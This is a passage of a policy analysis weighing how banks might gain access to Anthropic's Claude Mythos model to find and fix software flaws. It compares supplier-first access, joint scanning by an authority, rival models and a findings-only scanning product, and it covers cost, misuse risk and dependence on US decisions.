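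Another objection, based on the repair figures, is that banks have enough known flaws to fix and should not look for more. A bank with a long backlog will gain little from 500 new findings, though it will learn which of its flaws are the worst. Anthropic reports that many partners also use Mythos to write patches and to check new programs before release, which keeps the backlog from growing. A sensible condition for access would be that the bank first shows it can act on the findings, for example by repairing what it finds in one system before scanning the next.

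Banks outside the United States have an extra reason to hesitate, because they have to let an American company's model read their code, and the results amount to a list of ways to break in. By default, Anthropic keeps data from users of its Fable models for 30 days so that it can look for misuse. It is preparing an arrangement that keeps these records on the customer's own systems, and until then it lets some customers use the models without having their data stored. Glasswing partners could also reach Mythos through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services, which many banks already trust with customer data. A bank can limit the risk further by starting with its public website, which attackers can already probe. These measures don't help a bank that is worried about the American government rather than Anthropic.

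The June order showed how much users depended on both models. *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes frustration across the security and technology industries after the suspension. A bank with a second supplier, as BNY had, could have continued its search. But *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. A second American supplier protects a foreign bank against a technical fault or a commercial dispute, but perhaps not against a US government decision.

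Early access also requires someone to choose which banks get it. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). A private company was thus deciding which banks could search for their flaws first, and some of those banks are its customers or could become customers. But someone had to choose quickly in April, and no public body was ready to test a bank's security and issue log-ins within a week. Anthropic suggested that an independent body with members from companies and governments might take over this kind of work in the medium term. Such a body could publish its criteria and hear appeals, but it would be slower, and even a few weeks' delay would be a serious loss when the lead is two to four months.

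Small banks are the least likely to be chosen. For most of the organisations in its June expansion, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. An Italian co-operative bank with 30,000 customers falls far short of that. It might also be unable to afford the search. After the free credits, Mythos cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, and the thorough search of OpenBSD in Anthropic's spring tests cost nearly $20,000. At that price, searching 50 programs would cost a bank about $1 million.

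But a small bank buys most of its software. If its suppliers have access to the model, the bank gets most of the benefit without using it. The bank then has to install the patches, and it may need help doing that.

### Software makers first

One alternative, then, is to give suppliers access before banks. A supplier can find and fix a flaw once for all its customers, and nobody has to judge whether a particular bank deserves access. Anthropic moved in this direction in June. In August it also set up a fund of $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source projects find and fix flaws, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

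If suppliers get the models before banks do, nobody searches the programs that large banks write for themselves, or the connections between those programs and the ones they buy. Banks also receive many patches at once and may need a month to install each one, while attackers study the same patches. Suppliers could reduce this second problem by telling banks in advance which product will need an urgent update and on what day, without describing the flaw. Banks could then reserve staff and a maintenance slot.

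### Joint scanning by an authority

An authority could get access to the model and search for flaws on behalf of many banks. ENISA could have done this in Europe, or a body like NPCI in India. Small banks would be covered, Anthropic would vet one partner instead of hundreds, and the authority would see when the same flaw turned up at several banks.

In practice, the authority would need engineers who understand each bank's systems well enough to run the programs and judge the findings. It would also hold flaws from many banks in one place, which carries the risks already described for groups of banks that scan together. If the authority is also the supervisor, a bank may be reluctant to hand over code that could reveal grounds for a fine. Supervisors could promise not to punish a bank for flaws found this way if it repairs them by an agreed date. Authorities also are not guaranteed access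 to the model, as the Fed's three months without it showed.

Joint scanning therefore seems best suited to systems that banks already share, such as an instant payment network, where one operator knows the code and can repair it.

### Rival models

OpenAI gave more organisations access to its cyber model than Anthropic gave to Mythos, which was limited to roughly 40 at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). OpenAI offered a cyber version of GPT-5.5 to British and Japanese banks, and Japan accepted, according to Cyber Daily. The Japanese finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, called this a big step forward but still expected the country's banks to get Mythos too.

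GPT-5.5 was the nearest substitute for a bank shut out of Glasswing, and in the British tests it was about as capable as the early version of Mythos. Such a bank would lose little by using GPT-5.5 to search for flaws immediately instead of waiting for Anthropic. The bank might also benefit from using both models later, because two models from different companies are less likely to miss the same flaws.

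A model from a European company such as France's Mistral would reduce the dependence on Washington, and a bank might be able to run it on its own machines without sending code outside. It would give banks a head start only if it came close to Mythos before attackers had something similar. If Mistral published it as an open-weight model, attackers would get it on the same day as the banks. The banks would still be better off than if only attackers used such models, but they would have no head start, and the outcome would depend on how quickly they fixed flaws.

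### Results without the model

Giving banks the model's findings without the model itself changed the debate more than any other option. Since 21 August, business customers have been able to scan their code with Claude Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security. The customer chooses a program, and the product returns a list of flaws, each with severity and confidence ratings and a suggested fix. A person must approve every patch. Customers never communicate with Mythos directly, so they can't ask it to write an exploit. Anthropic argues that this makes misuse much less likely, and it is working with security companies to build Mythos into their products in the same way.

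This answers several of the objections to early access. A stolen account for such a product is worth less to a criminal than one for the model itself, particularly if he doesn't have the target bank's source code. A small bank can get access by subscribing, without an invitation. Banks still depend on Anthropic and the American government, and still have to show them their code.

The scans also can't do everything that banks and supervisors wanted from Mythos. The hired attack teams that Banco de España proposed, for example, have to work with the model directly. In October Anthropic opened a programme with three levels of access for security professionals, including some access to Mythos 5.1. It moved the Glasswing members to a level called Specialized Access. A bank's testers can now apply for the level that suits their work.

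By the autumn, banks outside the group of about 50 chosen organisations could also search their code with a Mythos model. This may have come too late for the oldest flaws in their slowest systems, since by the British estimate attackers could have had a similar model at about the same time. A bank that can repair a flaw in 20 days may still benefit from getting each new version a little early.
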